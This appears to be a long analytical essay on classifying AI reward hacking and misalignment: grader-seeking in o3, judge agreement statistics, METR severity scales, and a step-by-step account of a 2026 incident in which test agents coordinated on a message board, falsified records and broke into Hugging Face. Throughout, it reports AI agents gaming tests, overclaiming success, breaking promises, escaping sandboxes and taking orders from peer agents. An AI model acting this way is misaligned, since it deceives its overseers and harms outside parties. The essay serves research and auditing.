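A positive gap means the model followed the grader's preference over the user's. The two preferences must conflict for the test to work. In earlier trials with only one preference, models often treated it as everyone's, so a model acting to please users could look like one acting to please the grader.

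Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but on three of the four tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible. Even so, the result makes the absolute size of any preference for the grader less certain than a change in that preference measured with the same documents.

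The researchers tested four versions of o3 from successive points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The main result is that, across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Its choices among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

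They also tested honesty. In one task, an agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then break that promise to finish its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty about doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version. However, the late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Most of the difference came from the late version becoming much more honest when it believed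 the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

This is good evidence against the idea that the late model had only learned habits with no connection to the grader. It also counts against a strong reading of Turner's argument, since the choice of quotation mark doesn't affect whether code works. But the experiment doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. A schemer that pleased its grader to avoid being changed would behave the same way, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both motives in their definition. The tasks were also short, and the evidence for a rise comes from a single training run. The tested versions lacked safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

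### Misconduct that spreads

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to edit the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On short programming problems that offered two ways of building a list, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to hack, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so training on one kind of hack seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

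Hacking can also lead to more serious misconduct. According to Højmark and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can lead to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of misbehaviour also behaves badly on unrelated prompts. A narrow fault in the reward can therefore have broad effects, but this doesn't show that every model that cheats on tests has acquired bad intentions. Nor does the misbehaviour always spread to every setting. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model from Anthropic researchers that seeks to hack in coding tasks but behaves well in ordinary chat.

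A smaller experiment, described in *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, measured the spread from mild to serious hacks. After a model learned to hack on tasks where hacking did minor harm, its rate of successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training on tasks with no oversight also raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1-mini. But all the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the model may have partly learned how to respond to that kind of task. The result is some evidence that using milder training examples offers little protection, but weaker evidence that hacking will spread to quite different situations.

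As with ChatGPT's goblins, a record should list the original fault and its spread separately. Correcting the reward for the original hack is still worthwhile, but it may not remove a drive the model has already learned.

Developers can sometimes limit the spread by changing the training prompt, a method called inoculation prompting. If training is likely to reward a hack, they say in the prompt that hacking is acceptable there, so the model can hack without disobeying them. Højmark and colleagues say that this partly works but can still lead to unwanted behaviour. Its partial success suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends on what it was told as well as what it did, which fits the experiment with honest answers.

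A related method, recontextualization, generates an answer under one prompt and trains the model on it under another. The researchers in that experiment had used it to increase hacking, by removing the permission to hack before training. Developers can also do the reverse and add the permission after the answer is generated. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt explains that developers would need this form of inoculation to train on real users' requests, since the answers already exist. He expects it to work less well.

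### A patchwork of drives towards apparent success

Greenblatt's essay is mainly about how AI models behave in daily use. He relied heavily on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often letting them work alone for long periods on tasks that are hard to check. He found that they skipped difficult parts, claimed to have finished, and played down problems.

In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, which it described as keeping the old versions for compatibility. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. When he asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

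In another case, several agents had worked on the same problem, and one had cheated to get a much better score. Greenblatt asked a model to combine their approaches. The model did so without clearly pointing out the cheating, but identified it immediately when he asked.

Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks the models are driven less by a single goal of looking successful than by a collection of habits and motives that did well in training. Mallen and Shlegeris's term for such a collection is a "kludge". Greenblatt suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check work is the main cause of the behavior. He doesn't think it is deliberate sabotage, and says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

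The most informative part of Greenblatt's account is that the model readily admits a problem when asked. This makes simple ignorance a less likely explanation, at least where the model answers correctly without doing further work. It also fits poorly with a determined effort to deceive. But a model may notice a problem only when a question points to it, and Greenblatt says he often can't tell a lack of ability from a bad motive.

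His evidence is also limited because it comes from his own experience, supplemented by what others told him, and he gives few counts. He chose unusually hard tasks and pushed the models close to their limits, which probably made the problems more common. Anthropic has since released newer models, and he thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. His essay is therefore more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for estimating how often current models behave this way.

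One of those hypotheses shows why it helps to consider the behaviours in the patchwork separately. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalized long answers or cut off those that exceeded the limit, which would teach a model to finish early whether or not the work looked good. Claiming that the work was complete is a separate behaviour that could come from graders who believed such claims. Developers could fix the early stopping by changing how training handles long tasks, but to fix the claims they would need graders who check what the model left out.

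## Checking the labels and grading severity

The usual way to check whether a scheme gives consistent labels is to have two judges label the same cases independently and count how often they agree. This count can mislead when one label is much more common than the others, because the judges would often agree even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

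Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

### When 86% agreement is not much

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents small machine learning tasks with a planted shortcut. Each agent wrote a program to predict a value from 50 numbers and could see its score on a public test set. A hidden test set without the shortcut showed whether the score was genuine. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged which of the 1,258 runs were reward hacking.

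In one type of task, the values to predict were coin flips, so no honest program could expect to get more than 50% right. The judges agreed on 363 of the 420 runs, or 86.4%. But Claude flagged only 49 runs and GPT-5.4 only 88, so they would often have agreed by chance that a run was clean:

chance agreement = (49/420 × 88/420) + (371/420 × 332/420) ≈ 0.72

κ ≈ (0.864 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.51

Prasad and colleagues report 0.521. The small difference probably comes from a few runs that a judge marked "unclear". The disagreement is easier to see in the flagged runs alone. Of the 96 runs that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 41.

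Kappa was much higher for the other two types of task, at 0.887 and 0.941, because their shortcuts are easier to recognize. In one type, each record belongs to a user or device that also appears in the training data. An agent can look up that user's or device's earlier values instead of predicting new ones, and a judge can see the lookup in the code. In the coin-flip task, an agent can beat 50% by trying many programs and keeping the one that happens to score best. On the smallest public test set, which had 20 rows, a random guesser gets at least 13 right about 13% of the time, and the best of ten independent guessers does so about 76% of the time. Prasad and colleagues attribute the low kappa on this task to judges disagreeing about what counts as luck and what counts as hacking.

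Even when the judges agreed on the label "reward hacking", they applied it to different failures. The ordinary instructions banned using the test answers but did not ban looking up a user's earlier values. The target was wrong in those runs by the working test, because a program could earn a good public score by permitted means and still be useless to new users. A second version of the instructions banned such lookups, so an agent that used one anyway had a method failure. The extra rule lowered the overall hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

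### Judges who make the same mistake

A second model is an imperfect check on the first, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. Prasad and colleagues compared their two judges with human labels on a small set of mostly difficult runs. Excluding unclear cases, each judge matched the human on 19 of 25. Where the judges agreed with each other, their verdict matched the human's on 18 of 23. These runs were harder than average, so the figures don't measure the judges' general accuracy.

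*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example. The researchers trained coding models that learned to fake passing their tests, then asked judges to classify whether the reasoning one model wrote before cheating admitted the trick, hid it, or presented it as legitimate. The table counts the last two as deceptive.

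| Judge | Kappa | Agreement with human | Called deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.699 | 87.3% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.739 | 89.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.829 | 93.3% | 30.1% |

The rates come from samples of different size. The models judged 491 cases, and the human judged a random 150 of them. But the reported kappa makes it possible to estimate what GPT-5.5 did on those same 150. An agreement of 0.873 and a kappa of 0.699 imply a chance agreement of about 0.58. If GPT-5.5 called a share q of the 150 cases deceptive, and we treat the labels as simply "deceptive" or "not deceptive", then

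0.24q + 0.76(1 − q) ≈ 0.58, so q ≈ 0.35

The difference in samples therefore explains very little of the gap. It also follows that in nearly all of the 19 cases where they disagreed, GPT-5.5 labeled the case as deception and the human did not. Kappa doesn't reveal a bias like this, so an audit should also compare how often each judge uses each label.

Comparing the models only with each other would have hidden the problem, because each pair agreed on at least 93.3% of the 491 cases. There was only one human annotator, who may have been too lenient. More human labels would help show whether the annotator was, but adding model judges might only repeat the same bias.

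Hu and colleagues used a stricter rule to decide which runs were hacks. A run counted if its code contained one of three known tricks, passed the ordinary tests, and failed a second set of tests on which the tricks don't work. They inspected 400 of these runs and confirmed that every one was a hack. The rule therefore seems to mislabel few runs as hacks, but the inspection doesn't show how many hacks it misses. Some of the models also copied expected test results into their code, which is not one of the three tricks.

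### Judging the act or the outcome

Judges can also disagree because they are answering different questions. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tested eight models on nine programming problems with faulty tests, such as tests that rejected some valid solutions. Across the four main conditions, models edited the test files in 95 runs, and the study counted all 95 as reward hacking. The submitted solution was correct in 70 of these runs and wrong but able to pass the edited tests in 10. The other 15 runs fit neither description.

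In one condition, models received a written ban on manipulating tests and a tool for reporting faulty ones. The table compares the 360 runs in that condition with the 360 runs in the condition where they received neither.

| What the model did | Neither | Ban and reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote fixed answers into its code | 50 | 4 |
| Edited the tests, correct solution | 30 | 6 |
| Edited the tests, wrong solution passed | 2 | 3 |
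| Edited the tests, other | 3 | 6 |
| Total hacks | 85 (23.6%) | 19 (5.3%) |

If we leave out the edits that came with a correct solution, the rates fall to 15.3% and 3.6%. The intervention looks about equally effective under both definitions, reducing the rate by 78% under the study's and 76% under the looser one. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash edited the tests in 24 runs, but its solution was correct in 23 of them, and those 23 would no longer count as hacks under the looser definition.

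The researchers judged the act because that rule can be fixed in advance and does not depend on how somebody later checks the solution. This suits the method label. Still, 46 of the 70 edits with correct solutions happened in conditions without the written ban, so some of those models may have thought they were repairing a broken test. However, models disclosed the edit in their submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 runs, which counts against them. A record should therefore have separate entries for the edit, the correctness of the solution, and whether the model disclosed the edit.

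### Seeing the code or the whole transcript

A judge can only label failures that show up in the material it is given. In the same study, a GPT-4o judge read each problem and the final code but not the earlier commands, so it could not detect whether the model had edited the tests. The researchers ran a separate check for changes to the test files. Without that check, they would have found about 50 hacks instead of 85 in the condition with neither the ban nor the reporting tool, and about 4 instead of 19 in the condition with both. The reduction would have appeared to be 92% instead of 78%, because those measures worked better against fixed answers than against edits to the tests.

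How much a judge needs to see depends on the failure. In BaitBench, when at least one judge found the exploit directly in the code, the cited lines made up a median of 8.7% of the program. In the coin-flip task, both judges flagged 41 runs, and in all of them the judgment depended on evidence from the agent's earlier steps. The final program might look ordinary, and only the record of repeated attempts would show how the agent had chosen it.

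### Setting a threshold on suspicion

Some judges give a score instead of a label, so someone has to choose a cut-off. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to repair faults in working business and chat software. A judge then gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 marked questionable behaviour, such as looking for solution files, and a score of at least 0.85 marked a strategy for passing the checks without making the intended repair.

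Four models judged the same 2,272 runs by the same procedure.

| Judge | Scored 0.3 or more | Scored 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The kappas for pairs of judges ranged from 0.121 to 0.670. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a kappa of only 0.204, but the correlation between their rankings of the runs was 0.854. They largely agreed about which runs were more suspicious and disagreed about how high the scores should be. If one judge gives three runs scores of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, and another gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, both rank the runs in the same order, but a cut-off of 0.3 flags none of them using the first judge's scores and two using the second's.

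In such cases, researchers can choose a separate cut-off for each judge, using runs that people have labelled. This won't help if the judges rank the runs differently. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash put 82.5% of runs in the same category, but their rankings correlated at only 0.537. Some of the disagreement in ranking may be noise among runs that both considered harmless.

Fu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, the strictest of the four judges, for their main analysis of reward hacking. They caution that the comparison doesn't show which judge is most accurate. The comparison also leaves out 728 of the 3,000 runs, mostly because Opus 5.5 refused to score 696 of them. If it refused the runs that looked most like hacking, the remaining runs are milder than the full set.

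### Marking a cause as uncertain

Outsiders often have to classify a failure from news reports, which rarely explain the technical cause. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has a scheme for such cases. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes how annotators label a system's goal, its technology and the cause of its failure. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they think it more likely than not. They also link each label to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning in a comment.

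In one incident, Facebook's translation software turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", and Israeli police arrested the man who had posted it. The system's goal is obvious from the reports, and annotators can infer the likely causes from earlier translation failures and expert knowledge. In the worked example, these are biased data and too little training data.

When annotators had covered about 12% of the database, their labels were split roughly evenly between "known" and "potential". Leaving out the "potential" labels would have discarded about half of their work, while presenting them as established would have overstated the evidence. Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that the cause is opaque, which may be right when the reports lack technical detail. But judges in BaitBench and Incident-Arena disagreed even though they had detailed records,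 so an unclear definition or cut-off may also explain disagreement. Auditors should rule that out before concluding that the cause is unknowable.

### Why severity needs its own scale

Even a reliable label doesn't show how serious a failure was. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the separate part of the system that graded its work. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected a faulty test and left a comment explaining why. Both cases could count as tampering because both models interfered with a grader, but only Claude Opus 5 broke into another part of the system.

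METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, grades severity on two scales, overreach and deception. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not supposed to. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users or discouraging them from investigating.

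METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* applies both scales to 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the behaviour. An agent in the lowest tier stays within the bounds of its task, one higher up gets around routine security or monitoring, and one in the top tier resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, judging overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

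The tiers help developers identify the safeguards they need, even if an incident did no damage. An incident's tier may not match the harm it caused, since one agent might escape a sandbox and do nothing further, while another might delete valuable data without leaving its permitted workspace.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. A single scale would have hidden the difference between these and the other 19. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

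Some cases are still hard to grade. An OpenAI model disguised blocked material to get it past a security scanner, but was open about this in its output. A grader needs to decide whether detection by the scanner or by a reader matters. "Knowingly" is also hard to judge, because an agent that forgot an instruction may look the same as one that ignored it.

The incidents are also not a random sample. METR chose 18 from its own evaluations because they were especially interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it found to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it discloses. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

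The grader, Opus 4.7, is an Anthropic model, and many of the incidents involve Anthropic's models, so its grades should also be checked for favouritism. Prasad and colleagues tested for this by comparing verdicts on agents from each judge's own model family with verdicts on agents from other families. They found no significant effect, but those verdicts were about whether a run was a hack, and the result could be different for severity.

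### Measuring how often it happens

METR's collection shows how serious incidents can be but not how common they are. To measure how common they are, researchers need to count ordinary sessions, including those where nothing went wrong. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organization's own use. Its judges looked for two behaviours, overselling success and evading monitoring, and found severe cases of each in around 2% of sessions.

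In some of these sessions, agents added changes to a project's main code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. In others, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Overselling is close to what METR calls deception, but evading monitoring can involve both deception and overreach, so the two sets of results don't correspond exactly.

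The 2% figure is far below the average cheating rates in CheatBench, but CheatBench plants an opportunity to cheat in every task, while many real sessions may offer none. Transluce's figure also counts only severe cases, so it depends on which cases the judges rated as severe.

When a behaviour is rare, even a few false alarms can distort the result. Suppose 172 of the 8,600 sessions (2%) contain a severe case, and a judge finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions, or about 84. The measured rate is then 3%, and a third of the flagged sessions are false alarms. Having people check a sample of the flagged sessions would reveal the false alarms, but finding missed cases would require checking a sample of the unflagged sessions too.

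### A checklist for auditing a classification

- Write down the definition before labelling, including whether it concerns the act or the result.
- Have at least two judges label a random sample independently. Include a human, and include cases the scheme has labelled clean.
- Report raw agreement, kappa, and how often each judge used each label. If labels overlap, as in Terminal Wrench, calculate kappa separately for each one.
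- State whether the judges saw the final output, the full transcript or a record of changes to files.
- If the judges give scores, set the cut-off separately for each judge and test whether a slightly different one would change the result.
- Mark each cause as known or potential, and link it to the evidence.
- Grade severity separately, and say how the cases were collected before comparing companies or models.

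## One incident classified step by step and under rival schemes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and OpenAI each published an account of the incident on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a longer technical report, also covers the models' training and the company's repairs.

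METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of them, and they warn that it made mistakes. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so the evidence on training comes from OpenAI alone.

### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox without internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

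Some of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them found that it could leave messages for other agents in a service they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, within four hours the agents could cheat on any task by calculating its flag without attacking the software. But they had read the benchmark's published paper, and they expected the scorer to examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

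The agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined. They tried to swap their targets for easier ones, alter the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials on the public internet, and the next day agents got into the company's systems. OpenAI's technical report says they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

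### Filling in the record

| Entry | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal | OpenAI's, to measure its models' hacking ability | OpenAI's reports |
| Intended goal | Use the given weakness to get the flag, working alone inside the sandbox | Instructions, as METR describes them; design of the sandbox |
| Means ruled out | Any other route to the flag; contact with other agents; open internet access | Instructions for the first; sandbox design for the others |
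| Task grader | Checked only the flag | Both organizations |
| Grader the agents expected | One that also checked how they got the flag | Agents' reasoning and messages |
| Training reward | Unpublished, but it sometimes favoured similar behaviour | OpenAI's examples |
| Behaviour | Shared cheats, tampered with records, broke into Hugging Face | Transcripts and message board |
| Could honest work pass? | Not on the impossible tasks, as many agents had concluded | Both organizations |
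| Apparent aim | Mainly to learn how to trick the scorer | Inference from agents' reasoning |
| Unresolved | Exact prompt; how many agents declined; most of the training history | – |

The instructions are the best evidence of what OpenAI wanted. METR says the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the intended weakness and would fail if it used another approach. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders have to take METR's word for this.

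Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. In the transcripts METR sampled to check this, agents often wrote that their behaviour was outside the task, and METR found none that had concluded the attack was an intended part of it. One agent decided to continue after reasoning, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never received a correct answer from any model. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks (269 to 359) can't be solved as intended. If they are right, models had given correct answers to at least 71 of those tasks, which is possible if the scorer checks only the flag. The creators' estimate may also be too high.

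### What the agents were after

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited getting solutions or the records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 cited both. The main reason was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and to get solutions or records for about 30%.

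These figures are uncertain. METR did not have time to inspect the labels closely, and it notes that an agent might want another agent's records for reasons other than copying a solution.

OpenAI's technical report says instead that the agents were looking to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's account of the motive fits the order of events better, because the agents could already calculate their flags when the attack began. OpenAI's shorter account also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of what they thought the grader would check.

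The right fix depends on what the agents were looking for. Keeping solutions off the internet would have removed much of the incentive if they were looking for answers, but it would have done little if they were mainly looking for ways to trick the scorer.

### Was the reward or the learned goal at fault?

The attack happened while OpenAI was evaluating the agents, not training them, so there is no training reward to look up. The evaluation's scorer gave no extra points for the attack, but that doesn't show how a training reward would have scored it.

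OpenAI's review of earlier training runs offers some evidence that the reward was at fault for the probing. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

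The message board has a different history. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalized from this to improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. Training then reinforced the behaviour. Over one run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. As with ChatGPT's goblins, the case needs both labels, because the behaviour began as generalization and training later rewarded it.

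The entry for the attack on an outside company has to be "unknown". In May, an agent in a training experiment used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this earned any reward. The step from probing a sandbox to breaking into another company was a failure of generalization if training never rewarded anything like the attack; otherwise, the reward was at fault for that step too.

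### Target, pursuit and method

The assigned target was sound, because OpenAI would have got what it wanted if an agent had captured its flag by permitted means. The scorer had a loophole, since it would accept a calculated flag, which is not evidence of hacking ability. But the loophole did not cause the attack. If the agents had known about it, they could have submitted their calculated flags and stopped.

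Many agents also took on a second target, to find a way for the whole group to deceive the scorer. That target was wrong because reaching it by any means would have been bad. But it came from other agents rather than from OpenAI's scorer, so the repair has to address whose goals an agent will adopt.

Excessive pursuit is the clearest label. An agent that tried the intended weakness, concluded that the task was impossible and said so would have been behaving well. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they could reason for longer. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

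(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The label fits the agent that founded the board better than it fits the agents that arrived on 11 July. The later agents often joined the attack soon after finding the board, so running out of honest options explains less of what they did. A shorter time limit would probably have prevented the attack, which took days to develop, but not the universal cheat, which took four hours.

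The method label applies where a task had an honest solution, because capturing the flag as intended would have been acceptable. An impossible task had no permitted method to compare with, and the mistake was to continue at all. The altered records need a method entry whether or not the task was solvable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had made the record show a false command or result. All were small tests of the technique.

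The attack would presumably rank high for overreach on METR's severity scales. Deception is harder to grade. The agents put great effort into fooling the scorer and often tried to get past automated security checks, but METR found little reasoning about deceiving people. Exceptions included a harmful change to Hugging Face's code that an agent described as a diagnostic test.

### Why one label for the group fails

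The agents that joined did not all behave as if they had the same goal. Some risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent hesitated over an experiment that would probably have ruined its run, and another urged it to go ahead, arguing that its score was already lost. The first agent eventually decided to run the experiment, but METR could not confirm that it did.

A different agent had invented a way to send the group information about the scorer after an agent submitted its work. Minutes before submitting, it removed this mechanism from its own run because it judged the risk to its task too high. The first agent gave up its remaining chances for the group, while this one protected its own score, so "seeking a high score" describes this one much better. The first agent's motive is still ambiguous, because an agent that expects to fail gives up little by helping the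 group.

Some agents mainly followed others. One of them recognized that running unauthorized code at Hugging Face would go beyond its instructions, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. It failed by accepting an instruction from an agent that had no authority to give one. Better scoring of the original task would not address this failure.

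A few agents declined. METR describes one that recognized the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it, and OpenAI quotes two refusals for similar reasons. Others refused only some actions. One agent refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering.

Neither organization says how many agents declined. Of the 533 agents that METR counts as active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, which leaves at most 53 that didn't, and some of those may have been busy with other work. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation never used the board, but many may never have found it, so their absence isn't evidence of good behaviour.

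The agents that declined don't belong under a label for the attack, but OpenAI would surely have wanted them to report it. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, which suggests giving agents a reporting channel and training them to use it.

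Each run therefore needs its own labels, and the group needs a separate entry for coordination. An agent that shared one useful discovery may have done little harm alone, but hundreds of others could build on it.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay written before the August reports, called the case a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing task success in unintended ways. It suggested that training had made the AI want several things at once, including to succeed at the current task, to take actions that had worked before, and to become more capable in general. The later evidence supports such a mixture, which would count as a kludge under the behavioral selection model. This account doesn't explain why agents running on the same models sometimes refused.

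### What outsiders still can't fill in

The training entries are the weakest part of the record. OpenAI removed some details about the research model's training from METR's report, and METR could not run the model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, those experts could repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on the research model.

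In one experiment, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, so the behaviour depends heavily on context. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't say which model it used, so the result may not apply to the research model.

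### Translating one scheme into another

A label in one scheme could be translated into the others if every scheme described the same failures in different words. Krakovna and Kumar tried such a translation in 2019, in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*. They matched the gaps between the ideal, design and revealed specifications to the four Goodhart types, and added two levels to make the match closer.

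The model specification sits between the ideal and design specifications. It is the closest approximation to the designers' wishes that their chosen form of expression allows. For the boat, it would be the best reward function anyone could write using the information in the game. The implementation specification sits between the design and revealed specifications. It is what the computer runs, including the code of the agent and its environment.

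| Gap | What goes wrong | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The form of expression can't capture the whole goal | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designers choose a poor objective, which leads to specification gaming or side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | Flaws in the running system allow tampering | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The system behaves or learns badly although the objective was implemented correctly | No single type |

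The boat is an example of the extremal match. Following the course scored better than small departures from it, so the reward looked sensible near the intended behaviour. Circling the lagoon, which was far from anything the designers had in mind, scored better still. The vase case is also extremal, but there the reason is that the reward ignores whether the vase breaks.

Tampering is causal because the agent raises the score through the extra arrow in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams rather than by doing what the designers wanted.

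Krakovna and Kumar put mesa-optimization, where a trained network pursues an objective of its own, in the gap between implementation and revealed behaviour. If the training objective is treated as the goal and the network's objective as the proxy, mesa-optimization can take any of the four Goodhart forms. For example, a robot that scatters dust so that it can sweep again is an extremal case, and a robot whose objective is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner is a causal one.

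They were unsure that the model specification divides regressional from extremal failures, because a badly chosen form of expression can also go wrong systematically. They also could not give the adversarial type its own place. An adversary can exploit any difference between goal and score, so adversarial failures could appear anywhere between the ideal and the implementation.

In the comments, Hubinger matched outer and inner misalignment to the gaps much as Shah, Varma and colleagues later did. Krakovna agreed about inner misalignment but only partly about outer, because she counts tampering as an outer problem, caused by flaws in how the objective was implemented. On her view, one side of the three-part scheme contains both outer and inner failures.

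The July incident doesn't fit the mapping well either. The published benchmark requires the right flag and the right method, while OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. If OpenAI meant to use the published rule, the loophole lies between design and implementation, which the mapping pairs with tampering. But an agent that submits a calculated flag hasn't tampered with anything. If OpenAI chose to check only the flag, the same loophole lies between model and design, and the mapping calls it extremal. Yet it also meets the definition of a causal failure, because the agent raises its score in a way unrelated to its hacking skill.

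The attack itself fits no Goodhart type exactly. All four types describe a measure that stops tracking the goal as someone pushes the measure up, but the attack didn't raise the score. "Causal" describes the agents' aim, which was to change the records or the grading.

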